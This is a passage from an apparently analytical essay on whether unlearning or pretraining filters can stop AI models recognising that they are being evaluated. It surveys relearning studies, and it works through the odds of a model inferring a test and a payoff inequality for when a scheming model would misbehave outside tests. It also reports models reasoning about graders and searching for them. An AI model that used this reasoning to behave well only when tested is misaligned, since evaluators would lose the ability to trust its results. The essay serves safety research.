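Perfect oracles are rarely available, so Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with real unlearning methods, distilling each unlearned model into a student model that started with random weights. The students relearned more slowly than the original unlearned models, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Distillation helped less when the original unlearning had gone badly. In the arithmetic test, RMU had left the model with 62 per cent accuracy on the sums it was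 meant to keep, compared with 80 per cent for a better method.

Training a whole new student is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN

N is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the unlearned model to overwrite. With α at 0 the unlearned model is unchanged, and with both α and β at 1 only noise is left. The damaged model is then trained to imitate the undamaged one. More damage takes more training to repair but leaves less of the hidden knowledge. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the compute.

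These experiments mostly used very small models and a few hundred steps of retraining, a limitation that O'Brien and colleagues point out. Korean and multiplication are also skills rather than facts. A skill probably draws on more of the network than a date does, so an unlearning method can leave more of it behind.

### Recovery tests that supply the answer

The evidence that removed knowledge is only hidden comes mostly from experiments in which a researcher does something to the unlearned model and its scores go up. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that the scores may go up because the researcher has put new information into the model.

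They show this with Phi-1.5, which predates a popular set of questions about invented authors and so can't have learned the answers. They fine-tuned it on some of the questions, and its accuracy on the others improved significantly, although each concerned a different invented person. The questions evidently share patterns that help a model guess. In an unlearned model, the same improvement would have looked like recovered knowledge.

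A prompt can carry answers too. Some researchers use a search algorithm to find a string of 100 tokens that makes an unlearned model answer correctly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the string can hold about

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

of information. The right answer to a four-option question takes 2 bits, so giving the answers to 55 per cent of 1,300 questions takes about

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits.

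The string therefore has room for all the answers that earlier researchers said they had recovered. This doesn't show that it contains them, but Feng and colleagues showed that such a string can add knowledge. They overtrained a copy of a small Llama model on the questions and used the copy to find a string. When they put that string in front of the questions, the ordinary model's accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent.

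Results also depend on the form of the answer. After retraining, an unlearned model might choose the right letter about as often as the original did, but still give a low probability to the text of the right answer. The search-based attack reached 53.9 per cent accuracy when the model chose a letter and 26.3 per cent when it had to write the answer out.

Deeb and Roger's test withstands some of this criticism. They chose facts that share little information, and they compared the unlearned model with the original after the same retraining, so a general improvement at answering such questions should help both. They also tested a model that had never seen the birthdays, which is the kind of control Feng and colleagues want. But they couldn't easily run that control for the historical dates, which Llama already knew, and they scored answers only as multiple choice.

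Feng and colleagues also cite a result that is hard to explain as the model learning the answers again. Łucki and colleagues used RMU to lower a model's accuracy on questions about dangerous biology from 64.4 per cent to 29.9, then retrained it on just five examples from the retain set. Accuracy rose to 62.4 per cent. Five examples can't contain the answers to more than a thousand questions. They could, however, have restored the model's skill at guessing multiple-choice answers. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option gets 46 per cent of these biology questions right, but the retrained model scored 16 points higher than that.

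An independent experiment in 2026 examined what recovered answers show about whether knowledge was only hidden. It fine-tuned six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each made with a different method, on school mathematics problems, which contain no biology. The RMU version's accuracy on dangerous biology rose from 28.1 to 69.5 per cent, close to the original model's 73.2, while its general knowledge score fell slightly. In the version made with gradient difference, accuracy on dangerous biology rose from 26.4 to 54.1 per cent, but general knowledge also rose, from 24.9 to 54.7, because unlearning had badly damaged the model's overall abilities and the new training partly restored them.

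*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a similar case. Retraining a model damaged by gradient ascent raised its general accuracy from about 26 to 55 per cent, and its accuracy on the knowledge targeted for removal rose too. The study also supports the view that removed knowledge is only hidden, because retraining restored the most knowledge where the unlearning methods had looked most successful.

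In the 2026 experiment, before fine-tuning on mathematics problems, the experimenter tried to recover knowledge by suppressing a direction in the activations of the RMU version and of a close variant. The experimenter then read the models' reasoning on questions they now answered correctly. It supported the answer in only 40 per cent of cases for RMU and 47 per cent for the variant. In the rest, it contradicted the answer, made no sense or otherwise failed to support it.

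This probably overstates the spurious share of the recovery, which it would put at more than half. Even for questions that the models had got right all along, the reasoning supported the answer only 60 to 63 per cent of the time, so much of the incoherence came from the unlearning. The samples were also small, and one person decided what counted as genuine. The result is a good reason to discount recovery figures based on multiple choice, but a substantial share of the recovered answers still look like real knowledge.

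### Knowledge a model never learned

The most direct way to avoid hidden knowledge is to keep it out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their filter searched for about 6,000 specialist terms. The stricter version dropped any document containing two or more, which removed 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents. In the milder version, a small classifier checked some of the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless.

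O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific papers over 10,000 steps. The filtered models improved but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered one. For comparison, they applied circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations when it processes dangerous text, to an unfiltered model. That model's knowledge returned after a small amount of the same training.

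Fine-tuning the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles made the difference even clearer. The model with circuit breaking recovered its dangerous knowledge, while the filtered models didn't change. This would be expected if circuit breaking had hidden the knowledge and the filtered models had never had it, since training on unrelated text can bring back hidden knowledge but can't teach a model facts the text doesn't contain.

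The filtered models could still use information given to them in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had another AI model write a question about each. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstract, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the abstract was in the prompt. The small gap may remain because a model answers best when it can combine what it reads with what it already knows. Circuit breaking did prevent the models from using the abstract this way, but none of the defences, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the abstract.

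The filtering experiment at Anthropic had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, lowered a model's accuracy on questions about weapons from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so the model's advantage over guessing shrank by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Its scores for general knowledge, code and prose didn't fall significantly. But the unfiltered model's score on the weapons questions was so low that the experiment can't show how well filtering would work on a model that scored highly. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether retraining would bring the knowledge back.

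They also found it hard to predict which filter would work. Of the six kinds of classifier they tried on synthetic documents, a large language model with written instructions scored best. But when they added it as a second stage after a smaller classifier, the combined filter slightly raised the model's score on the weapons questions. They suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones and that harm in this subject is hard to define in a short instruction.

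### What carries over to knowledge about testing

None of these studies tried to remove what a model knows about AI testing. The closest comparison is the facts Llama learned in pretraining, because models probably learn most of what they know about testing in the same way. A developer who used gradient difference or RMU to remove knowledge of testing should therefore expect most of it to remain in the weights. It might also return by accident, because developers often fine-tune a finished model for a new purpose. If fine-tuning on mathematics problems can bring back knowledge of biology, it might bring back knowledge of benchmarks too.

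Some knowledge about testing may be easier to remove. A model can learn to recognise tests late in its training, for instance by practising on tasks that come with an automatic grader. If Roger is right that what a model learns late is shallow, a developer might be able to remove these habits with simple methods. However, long practice on such tasks is very different from brief fine-tuning on invented birthdays, and may affect the model more deeply.

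Deeb and Roger's test could show whether the contents of particular benchmarks were gone. A developer could unlearn 500 unrelated questions from a published benchmark, retrain the model on 400 of them, and see whether it could complete the other 100 from memory. The same approach wouldn't work for knowledge of what tests usually look like, because those facts are not independent.

A reader of Deeb and Roger's work raised a general version of this problem. Suppose someone could remove everything a model knows about Harry Potter and nothing else. The model's remaining knowledge might fit so closely around the gap that a little retraining on the books would bring back the rest. A retraining test would then suggest that the facts had only been hidden, even though they had really been removed. The reply was that such a gap is hardly reassuring, since a misaligned model might notice it and work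 out what was missing. A model that knew about software testing, school exams and AI companies, but had never heard of anyone testing an AI, would have a gap like this.

Filtering avoids the problem of hidden knowledge, but it may work less well for knowledge about AI tests than it did for biology. Dangerous biology has a distinctive vocabulary, so a list of terms could pick out the documents to remove. Writing about AI tests uses words like "test", "score" and "evaluation", which also appear in writing about schools, medicine and software. A filter would have to be much better at judging what a document is about, and Chen and colleagues' trouble with their classifiers suggests that this isn't easy.

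The experiment with the abstracts applies only partly to whether a model could again conclude that it is being tested. Each abstract contained the answer to its question, so the model only had to read it, which is easier than inferring from cues that a situation is a test.

Lee and colleagues' oracle may be the most useful thing to borrow from these studies. A developer could pretrain a model without any text about AI testing and compare it with an ordinary model that had unlearned the subject. If the oracle also recognised tests, hidden memory couldn't be the reason, because it was never trained on text about them. If only the unlearned model recognised tests, and only after some retraining, hidden memory would be the likelier explanation. However, researchers can afford to pretrain such models only at small sizes, and a small oracle might fail to recognise tests because it reasons too poorly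 to work out what a larger one could.

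## Whether "I am being tested" follows from what a useful model must know

A capable model that has never read anything about AI testing will still have read about crash tests, drug trials, school exams and programs that engineers try out on dummy data. Whether it could conclude from this that "this is probably a test" depends on what knowledge the conclusion requires, and on whether anyone would want a model without that knowledge.

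### The premises

The inference can be written like this:

1. I am a software system, and an organisation made me.
2. Organisations check their products before they release them.
3. Checks often use staged cases instead of real ones.
4. The case in front of me looks staged.

So I am probably being tested.

Premises 2 and 3 are part of ordinary knowledge about engineering, experiments and exams. Anyone who knows that carmakers crash cars carrying dummies into walls, or that schools set maths problems about imaginary shopkeepers, already knows both premises. Premise 1 is situational awareness, but it is not about tests. Developers usually want a model to know what it is, and the system prompt often includes this information.

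Only part of premise 4 requires knowledge of AI tests. Someone who has read novels and exam papers could find it odd that every message in an inbox bears on the same dilemma, but would need that knowledge to recognise a puzzle from a published benchmark.

A forget set would surely include the sentence "developers test AI systems", but removing that sentence alone would achieve only superficial unlearning, because it follows from the first two premises.

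The premises also don't specify how often checks happen. A factory may test a kettle once before a customer boils it every day for ten years. If models were tested as rarely, a model that knew only premises 1 to 3 should assume that any given use is real. The conclusion "I am being tested" therefore depends mostly on premise 4.

*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) provides some evidence about which of these considerations models cite. Six small models classified 400 prompts as tests or real use and explained their answers. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, more than 90 per cent of the reasons concerned the prompt's format or obviously invented details, such as mock websites. A model could learn to notice both from exam papers. In models with around 12 billion parameters, that share fell to about 60 per cent, and about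 35 per cent of the reasons were either memories of a benchmark or reasoning about why somebody would send such a prompt. The 35 per cent figure doesn't separate the memories, which removal could reach, from the reasoning, which it mostly couldn't. The reasons the models gave also may not be what produced their answers.

Writing style alone can make a model suspect that it is being tested. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, paired programming questions with paragraphs written either like an AI researcher, with technical vocabulary and citations, or like an ordinary user. Models said they were being evaluated 13 to 27 percentage points more often when the paragraph was written like a researcher. A developer could hardly remove a model's knowledge of how academics tend to write.

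For three models, Baek and colleagues also compared a version that reasons before answering with one that answers directly. All were told in the system prompt that they were helping a real user, but the reasoning versions said "evaluation" 9.3 to 30.8 points more often. One sign they cited was a prompt's "textbook comprehensiveness", which a model can recognise from textbooks. The direct versions noticed similar features but judged them plausible in real life. The two kinds of model were also trained differently, so the reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

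### Why the family example is easier

In the invented family, the other facts establish with certainty who Camila's child is, and the developer knows every rule. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* lists ten rules for inferring that one person is another's child, so a developer could go through them and block each derivation.

Real-world inferences are looser. In an example from *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, a person oversees a company's operations, attends board meetings and signs executive decisions. These clues suggest that the person is the chief executive, but no rule sets how many such clues are enough.

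"I am being tested" is even more open-ended. Any feature more common in tests than in real use is evidence for it, including features nobody has thought of yet, so a developer can't write out the rules beforehand.

The conclusion "this is a test" also involves more than one fact. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 several questions about the same transcripts from two benchmarks, one based on software bugs and the other on professional work. The model almost never said that the motive behind the task was to measure performance, but when asked where the transcript came from, it nearly always said a test. Both answers are reasonable, because a benchmark can reuse real work, but a developer who wanted to remove "this is a test" would have to decide whether to target the model's belief about the motive or about the source.

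Two findings from *Do LLMs Really Forget?* suggest that weakening the supporting knowledge would not be enough. Fewer targets could be inferred when the researchers counted only facts the model held with high confidence, so facts it was unsure of had contributed to the leaks. Unlearning methods that preserved more than 80 per cent of a model's answers about nearby facts also usually preserved much of the support for the target.

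Since nothing here follows with certainty, the deductive closure of the model's knowledge won't identify a minimum cut. A developer can still ask which premise to break:

- Without premise 1, the model might tell users that it is a person.
- Without premise 2, it couldn't help a company plan a product launch.
- Without premise 3, it wouldn't understand a fire drill, a mock exam or a piece of test code.
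- Without the general ability behind premise 4, it couldn't warn a user that an email looks like a scam, since it would have lost its sense of when a story doesn't add up.

In the simplest case, deep unlearning of who Camila's child is required removing one additional fact. Preventing a model from working out that it is being tested may require removing at least some whole concepts, such as quality control or pretending.

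Another experiment by Singh and Chaudhary shows that several lines of evidence can support the same conclusion. They took 200 prompts that their models had confidently classified as tests. Rewriting the prompts to remove telltale wording changed the classification in 48.2 per cent of cases on average, and steering the models' activations changed it in 27.0 per cent. Doing both changed it in about 70 per cent, leaving roughly three in ten still classified as tests. Neither method removed any knowledge, but if a developer did remove one source of evidence, a model could similarly use the others to conclude that it is being tested.

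### An example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of what removal could achieve. If p is the probability of a test, the odds are p/(1 − p), and each new cue multiplies them:

odds after = odds before × r₁ × r₂ × r₃

Each r is a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more common the cue is in tests than in real use. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

A model working as an office assistant starts out believing that 5 per cent of its prompts are tests, which gives odds of 1 to 19. It then notices three things:

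- It has sole charge of a decision that a manager would normally make (4 times as common in tests).
- Every email in the inbox concerns that decision (5 times as common).
- Its instructions are unusually polished (twice as common).

Together the cues multiply the odds by 4 × 5 × 2 = 40. The odds become 40 to 19, a probability of about 68 per cent. If the model also recognised the scenario from a published benchmark, a cue with a ratio of 10, the odds would be 400 to 19, or about 95 per cent.

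| What the model has to go on | Starting estimate | Combined ratio | Probability of a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cues and a remembered benchmark | 5% | 400 | 95% |
| Three cues | 5% | 40 | 68% |
| Three cues, but it thinks tests are rarer | 1% | 40 | 29% |
| No informative cues | 5% | 1 | 5% |
| No informative cues, and it thinks tests are rarer | 1% | 1 | 1% |

Removing the memory of the benchmark lowers the model's estimate of the probability that it is being tested from 95 to 68 per cent. If removal also makes the model think that tests are rare, the estimate is 29 per cent. The model stays at its starting estimate only if the cues are uninformative, either because it doesn't know what they mean or because the evaluator has written a realistic test without them.

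The estimate may not stay at 29 per cent. The starting estimate fell from 5 to 1 per cent because the model had forgotten how much companies test AI. If it reasons from how much they test other software, it may return to 5 per cent, and the same three cues will then raise it to 68. The fall from 95 to 68 per cent is more durable because the model can't recover its knowledge of the benchmark by reasoning.

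The example also assumes that the cues are independent, so that one doesn't make another more likely among tests or among real prompts. This probably overstates the evidence, because a single evaluator wrote the whole scenario. If the polished instructions add no evidence beyond the other two cues, the combined ratio is 20 and the probability is 51 per cent instead of 68.

Removing a model's memory of the benchmark makes less difference when the model starts with a higher estimate that it is being tested. If that estimate is 30 per cent, the three cues alone raise it to 94 per cent, and adding the remembered benchmark raises it only to 99. It is unclear what estimate real models start with. The models Baek and colleagues tested said "evaluation" 15 to 55 per cent of the time even when the system prompt told them they were deployed, but the researchers had asked about evaluation directly and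 used artificial prompts.

Unprompted suspicion seems much rarer in ordinary use. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a March 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya looked for "metagaming", their term for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. They confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of a sample of internal coding conversations and 0.03 per cent of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic, counting only reasoning the models wrote down.

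Some measures of evaluation awareness would not detect a lower starting estimate. It reduces the odds for every prompt by the same factor, about 5.2 in the example, so the model still ranks the prompts in the same order. Li and colleagues score this order by how often a model rates a test as more test-like than a real conversation, and their twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. They chose the measure because asking about tests might make a model more suspicious of everything, and a uniform rise in suspicion would not change the score. A developer who relied on it would therefore also see no change when removal lowered the model's estimate from 68 to 29 per cent.

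Some evaluators wouldn't mind missing that change. In a forum comment, Igor Ivanov, who has built tests meant to be indistinguishable from real use, argues that it doesn't matter if models suspect they are being tested during deployment, as long as they can't tell tests from deployment. He thinks evaluators should focus on bringing the likelihood ratios close to 1, and that lowering the starting estimate achieves little.

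### What a model could rebuild by reasoning

A model that knows why companies check their products can guess roughly what a test of an AI system would look for. A company will want to know whether the system gives dangerous advice, lies to customers or makes expensive mistakes, because any of these could get the company sued. The model can also guess that a test of honesty will contain an opportunity to lie.

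A model can't work out arbitrary details, such as a benchmark's name, the number of scenarios a particular laboratory uses or the fictional company names its evaluators prefer.

GPT-5's behaviour shows how separate the two kinds of knowledge can be. Schoen and Nitishinskaya quote METR, which evaluates AI systems, as noting that GPT-5 sometimes correctly inferred that it was being evaluated but named the wrong organisation, such as Redwood Research. They add that the model may not have been mistaken, since it seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. Either way, it didn't need the right name to conclude that it was being tested. But nobody had removed any knowledge from GPT-5, so its behaviour can't show that a model would reach the same conclusion after removal.

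A model that lacks the arbitrary details may recognise a test and still fail to game it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that it might correctly identify a test of alignment but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction, when the evaluators want it to refuse dangerous ones. Removing those details should make such mistakes more common. This would only partly help the evaluator. The model would be less able to fake a good result, but it would still be choosing its behaviour to suit what it thinks the test rewards.

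Models can also learn about grading through reinforcement learning, in which they practise tasks and receive a reward when they do well. OpenAI put its reasoning model o3 through a stage of this training that aimed only to improve its abilities. The training included no alignment tests, but over that stage the share of such tests in which o3 mentioned an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Metagaming in general rose on tests of ability too. Longer reasoning doesn't explain this, since on one test metagaming increased while the reasoning stayed about the same length. The model also began to search its working environment for a grader.

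Schoen and Nitishinskaya call this kind of reasoning "convergently useful" because thinking about the grader can help with many tasks. A developer who had filtered out every document about AI tests would probably still train the model on many graded tasks. A model that reasons about how its code will be graded has begun to apply premise 2 to itself. However, o3's pretraining data probably included documents about alignment tests, so training on graded tasks may only have made it use that knowledge more often.

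### Models that build and test other models

Removal conflicts most directly with the use of AI systems to develop other AI systems. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The 80 per cent counts lines merged to production, and Anthropic's leaders have estimated 90 per cent or more when scripts and experimental code are included. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how much of the code is for training or testing models.

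The piece also describes some work that involves testing. Anthropic's researchers have used Claude to investigate why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. One employee says that people have the ideas and the models can "implement, test and evaluate" them much faster than before. In one project, Claude agents studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, but the agents designed every experiment.

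A model that does this work is given knowledge about testing in its prompts, so removing the same knowledge from its weights would achieve little. If removal did destroy the model's concept of a benchmark, the model couldn't work out why another model had scored badly on one. A developer could keep the knowledge only in a separate variant, but that variant would be the one helping to build its successors.

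To write evaluation code, a model needs general ideas such as graders, staged cases and questions held back from training, and it could work out much of this by reasoning even after unlearning. It doesn't need to know which safety tests its developer will run on it, so removing those details should make it little less useful. However, if the code for those tests is in the codebase the model works on, the model can read it there, and restricting access to those files may do more good than unlearning.

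This kind of work could also make some cues less informative. Words like "grader" and "benchmark" in a prompt suggest a test for most models, but they appear constantly in the real use of a model that works mainly on evaluation code, so their likelihood ratio should be closer to 1. Some tests may even look just like ordinary work. With every release, Anthropic gives the new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible, which someone at the company might also ask on a normal working day. A test of whether the model would sabotage that code would be harder to disguise, because the evaluator has to give the model a reason or an opportunity to sabotage it.

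### When a suspicion is too weak to act on

Supporters of removal could accept all this and reply that a rebuilt suspicion may be too uncertain, or come too late, to affect what the model does. Whether they are right depends on what the model stands to gain and lose. Let G be what a misaligned model gains by misbehaving in real use, and L what it loses by misbehaving in a test, for instance because its developers then retrain it. If p is the probability of a test, misbehaving pays when

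(1 − p)G > pL

which is the same as L/G < (1 − p)/p. The right-hand side is the odds against a test. In the example, it is about 0.05 when the model remembers the benchmark, 0.5 with the three cues alone, 2.5 when the model also thinks tests are rarer, and 19 when there are no informative cues and the starting estimate is 5 per cent.

Suppose the model would lose as much as it could gain, so that L/G is 1. It behaves well when it puts the chance that it is being tested at 68 per cent and misbehaves when it puts it at 29 per cent, so the test would expose it if removal lowered its starting estimate. If it would lose ten times as much as it could gain, it behaves well at 29 per cent too. A test without informative cues would still expose it, because its L/G of 10 is less than 19.

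The more durable effect of removal is that the model forgets the benchmark, but this exposes only models for which L/G is between about 0.05 and 0.5. Such a model would care rather little about getting caught. People who worry about deceptive AI usually have in mind a system that could lose everything it wants through one mistake, and in this example removal would not expose that system. But an AI that expected its developers to replace it soon anyway might have much less to lose.

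Real models may not weigh gains and losses like this. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that even a scheming model might detect signs of a test and not act on them, because it considers them unreliable or gives more weight to a system prompt that says it is deployed. A weak suspicion would then matter less than the calculation implies.

The evaluator can also benefit if the model becomes suspicious later. A model that doesn't remember the benchmark has to gather evidence during the test. Its estimate of the probability that it is being tested starts at 5 per cent and rises to 17 after the first cue, 51 after the second and 68 after the third. If L/G is 1, the model behaves well only above 50 per cent, so it would misbehave if an opportunity came between the first cue and the second. A model that had recognised the benchmark at the start would already be at 68 per cent and would behave well.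 The advantage disappears if the model can look for more cues before it does anything irreversible, as a cautious agent would.

The advantage of removal may also shrink as models get better at noticing cues. In each of the three commercial model families that Li and colleagues tested, the newest model was the best at telling tests from real use. Scores in Google's family, for example, rose from 0.76 to 0.87. If a newer model reads the same three cues more accurately, so that their ratios rise from 4, 5 and 2 to 6, 8 and 3, the cues together multiply the odds of a test by 144 instead of 40. A starting estimate of 1 per cent then becomes 59 per cent. At that probability, a model with as much to lose as to gain would behave well again, so removal would no longer expose it as it did its predecessor.

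## Whether evaluation awareness has returned where it was taken out

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that removed a model's knowledge of AI testing, by unlearning or by filtering the training text, and then checked whether the model still recognises tests. This would be the most direct way to find out whether evaluation awareness comes back. The closest studies either removed or measured something else.

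### Models that read little about AI

O'Brien's plan to filter out text about control and evaluation protocols could have led to such an experiment. He then worked on *Alignment Pretraining*, which filtered out much more. Its blocklist flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data, covering documents that discussed AI or unfavourably mentioned intelligent non-human characters such as HAL 9000. The team replaced the flagged documents with repeats of other documents, so the filtered model was trained on as much text as the unfiltered one.

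The team then gave both models 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to either the developers' goals or the model's own. On scenarios based on articles and similar sources about AI safety, the filtered model chose the misaligned action 31 per cent of the time and the unfiltered model 45 per cent. On scenarios based on textbooks, the figures were 22 and 40 per cent. These results suggest that text about AI affects what a model does, but they can't show whether either model concluded that it was being tested.

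The paper does describe a use for filtering out some knowledge of oversight. It suggests that detailed discussions of how developers monitor a chain of thought could help a model infer when somebody is reading its reasoning. O'Brien's later experiment is closer to this idea because it filtered out material on subverting human oversight, but the reported result covers what the models knew, not whether they recognised tests.

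The models from *Alignment Pretraining* are public, so another researcher could show the filtered and unfiltered versions the same transcripts and ask which came from tests. A difference in their answers would be informative, but finding none might not be, because models with 6.9 billion parameters may be too weak to infer much from cues. Both versions also went through the same later training on 2.15 million conversations, including 150,000 safety examples. If those examples resemble safety tests, they may have taught the filtered model some of what the filter removed.

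### Removing examples of awareness

In their 2025 study of scheming, Apollo Research and OpenAI removed evaluation awareness from one small part of the training data. They were using deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it acts. Early in this process, the developers select transcripts for the model to learn from. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn says that the team discarded every transcript in which the model showed awareness of being evaluated. Awareness still rose during training, even though the training run was very small.

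Anthropic has seen something similar. According to Li and colleagues, the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that stated awareness rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 differently, but Hobbhahn quotes that model's system card as saying that awareness again rose to about the same level as in Sonnet 4.5.

Hobbhahn concludes that no single company's mistake is responsible, and that any developer who trains a modern model with reinforcement learning should expect the same. Later reports of evaluation awareness from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, cited by Heidari and colleagues, fit this conclusion. They cover models including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5, although the companies measure evaluation awareness in different ways. But the companies' models are also trained on much of the same internet text and on graded tasks, and they undergo similar safety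 tests. Any of these could explain why evaluation awareness appears at all three companies.

The models in the study had already read about AI tests in pretraining, and filtering the transcripts did not remove that knowledge, so this is not a case of knowledge coming back after removal. Similarly, if a teacher throws out every sample essay in which the pupil wrote "I expect this will be on the exam", pupils who learn from the remaining essays will still know that there are exams.

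Discarding these transcripts achieved even less than superficial unlearning, because it removed only some examples of the model stating that it was being tested. The result shows that a model can become more aware of being tested without fresh examples of that awareness. But this model still had its knowledge of testing, so the result doesn't show whether its awareness could have increased without that knowledge.

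### Three possible sources

A model's awareness of tests could come from at least three sources:

- *Text about AI testing.* The model has read papers, news stories and benchmark questions, and recognises what they describe.
- *Graded tasks.* The model has practised on thousands of tasks that a program or another model scored, and has learned to expect a grader.
- *Inference from cues.* The model notices that something about the prompt is odd and works out why.

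The effect of removing text about testing depends on where the model's evaluation awareness comes from. If it comes from the text, awareness should fall and stay low until the model reads about testing again. If it comes from graded tasks, awareness should rise whenever the developer resumes training on them. If the model infers from cues that it is being tested, removing the text should have little effect, but making the test more realistic should reduce awareness considerably.

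The table shows predictions of whether the model would recognise tests after each of four kinds of training. Each of the last three columns gives the predictions if only one source matters.

| Training | Only text matters | Only graded tasks matter | Only inference matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about testing and graded tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Text about testing, no graded tasks | Yes | No | Yes |
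| Graded tasks, no text about testing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Neither | No | No | Yes |

Nearly all the evidence comes from models in the first row, where every theory predicts the same thing. The filtered model in *Alignment Pretraining* belongs roughly in the last row, since it wasn't trained on automatically graded tasks, but its main evaluation didn't measure evaluation awareness. Nobody seems to have tested a model from the third row.

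The sources probably combine. A model that learned from practice to expect a grader might need to have read about alignment tests to conclude "this is a test of my honesty". Without having read about them, it might conclude only that "something will check this answer".

### Awareness at each stage of training

There is some evidence for the second row, because the Allen Institute for AI publishes versions of its OLMo models from every stage of training. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, gave these versions the same 444 prompts from five safety benchmarks and sampled eight responses to each. Another model read the reasoning in each response and flagged the responses that explicitly considered whether this might be a test.

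At the end of pretraining, before the model had practised on graded tasks, only about 1.2 per cent of its coherent chains of thought mentioned a test. This could be because the model didn't recognise the tests or because it had no habit of remarking on them. Heidari and colleagues probed two OLMo 3 models and found that, even in the versions fresh from pretraining, activations distinguished benchmark prompts from real conversations. This suggests that the lack of a habit is at least part of the reason.

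They built their probe from the same "real user" and "AI evaluator" prompts as their steering direction, then applied it to benchmark questions that mention neither. The models seem to have connected the idea of an evaluator with the kind of question evaluators ask, even before any graded practice. However, the benchmark questions also differed from the real conversations in topic and length, which may have helped the probe tell the two apart.

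The next stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model is trained to imitate example responses. Heidari and colleagues found that the probe worked better after this stage, and that the direction it used hardly changed from then on. The models also began to mention tests more often. The table shows the percentage of responses to an honesty benchmark in which a judge found any sign of evaluation awareness, though most of these signs were weak or ambiguous.

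| Stage | 7-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| After preference training | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Final reasoning model | 3.2 | 6.1 |

Bharadwaj and Kirk found that the OLMo models voiced more suspicion of being tested during fine-tuning partly because they were copying DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that wrote the example responses. In a set of 6,735 safety prompts, 21 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's responses considered whether the prompt was a test. A developer could discard those responses, as Apollo and OpenAI did with theirs.

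The effect of the next stage, preference training, in which the model learns to favour the better of two responses, is harder to explain. Bharadwaj and Kirk found that it sharply reduced talk of tests, although 8 per cent of the preferred responses mentioned tests, compared with 1.6 per cent of the rejected ones. They suggest that the model was still learning from the many preferred responses that didn't mention a test. A reader disputed this in a comment on their post, arguing that in a simplified version of the mathematics only the difference between preferred and rejected responses matters, so talk of tests should have increased. In Heidari and colleagues' data, talk of tests fell in the smaller model but rose slightly in the larger one, so the effect may also depend on the prompts.

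Bharadwaj and Kirk found that mentions of tests increased by about half on average during the last stage of training, reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. On Fortress, the benchmark with the most realistic prompts, mentions at least doubled. Bharadwaj and Kirk started from an earlier comparison of OLMo 3 and OLMo 3.1 by the AI company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute. According to the models' documentation, both learned from the same data at every stage, but OLMo 3.1, which mentioned tests nearly twice as often, had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning.

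Text about testing can't explain that increase, because both models had read the same text, but the increase might still have depended on it. Before reinforcement learning began, the model had already read about tests and copied DeepSeek-R1's suspicions, so reinforcement learning may only have strengthened an existing habit. To find out, a developer would have to repeat the reinforcement learning with a model that had neither read about tests nor picked up the habit, which is the case in the third row of the earlier table.

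In the earlier work, models also refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often when their responses mentioned a test. Part of that gap may exist because blatantly harmful prompts provoke both suspicion and refusal. Bharadwaj and Kirk therefore compared responses that mentioned a test with responses to the same prompt that didn't. The link between suspicion and refusal seemed to grow during reinforcement learning, but it varied so much from one version of the model to the next that the trend is uncertain.

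### Graded tasks as relearning

If practice on graded tasks makes a model more aware of tests, it could undo a developer's attempt to remove that awareness. Fine-tuning on mathematics problems restored knowledge of biology, and graded tasks are much more closely related to testing than mathematics is to biology, so they might restore hidden knowledge of testing even more easily. A model that had never read about AI testing would have nothing to recover, but could learn from the tasks themselves that somebody checks its work.

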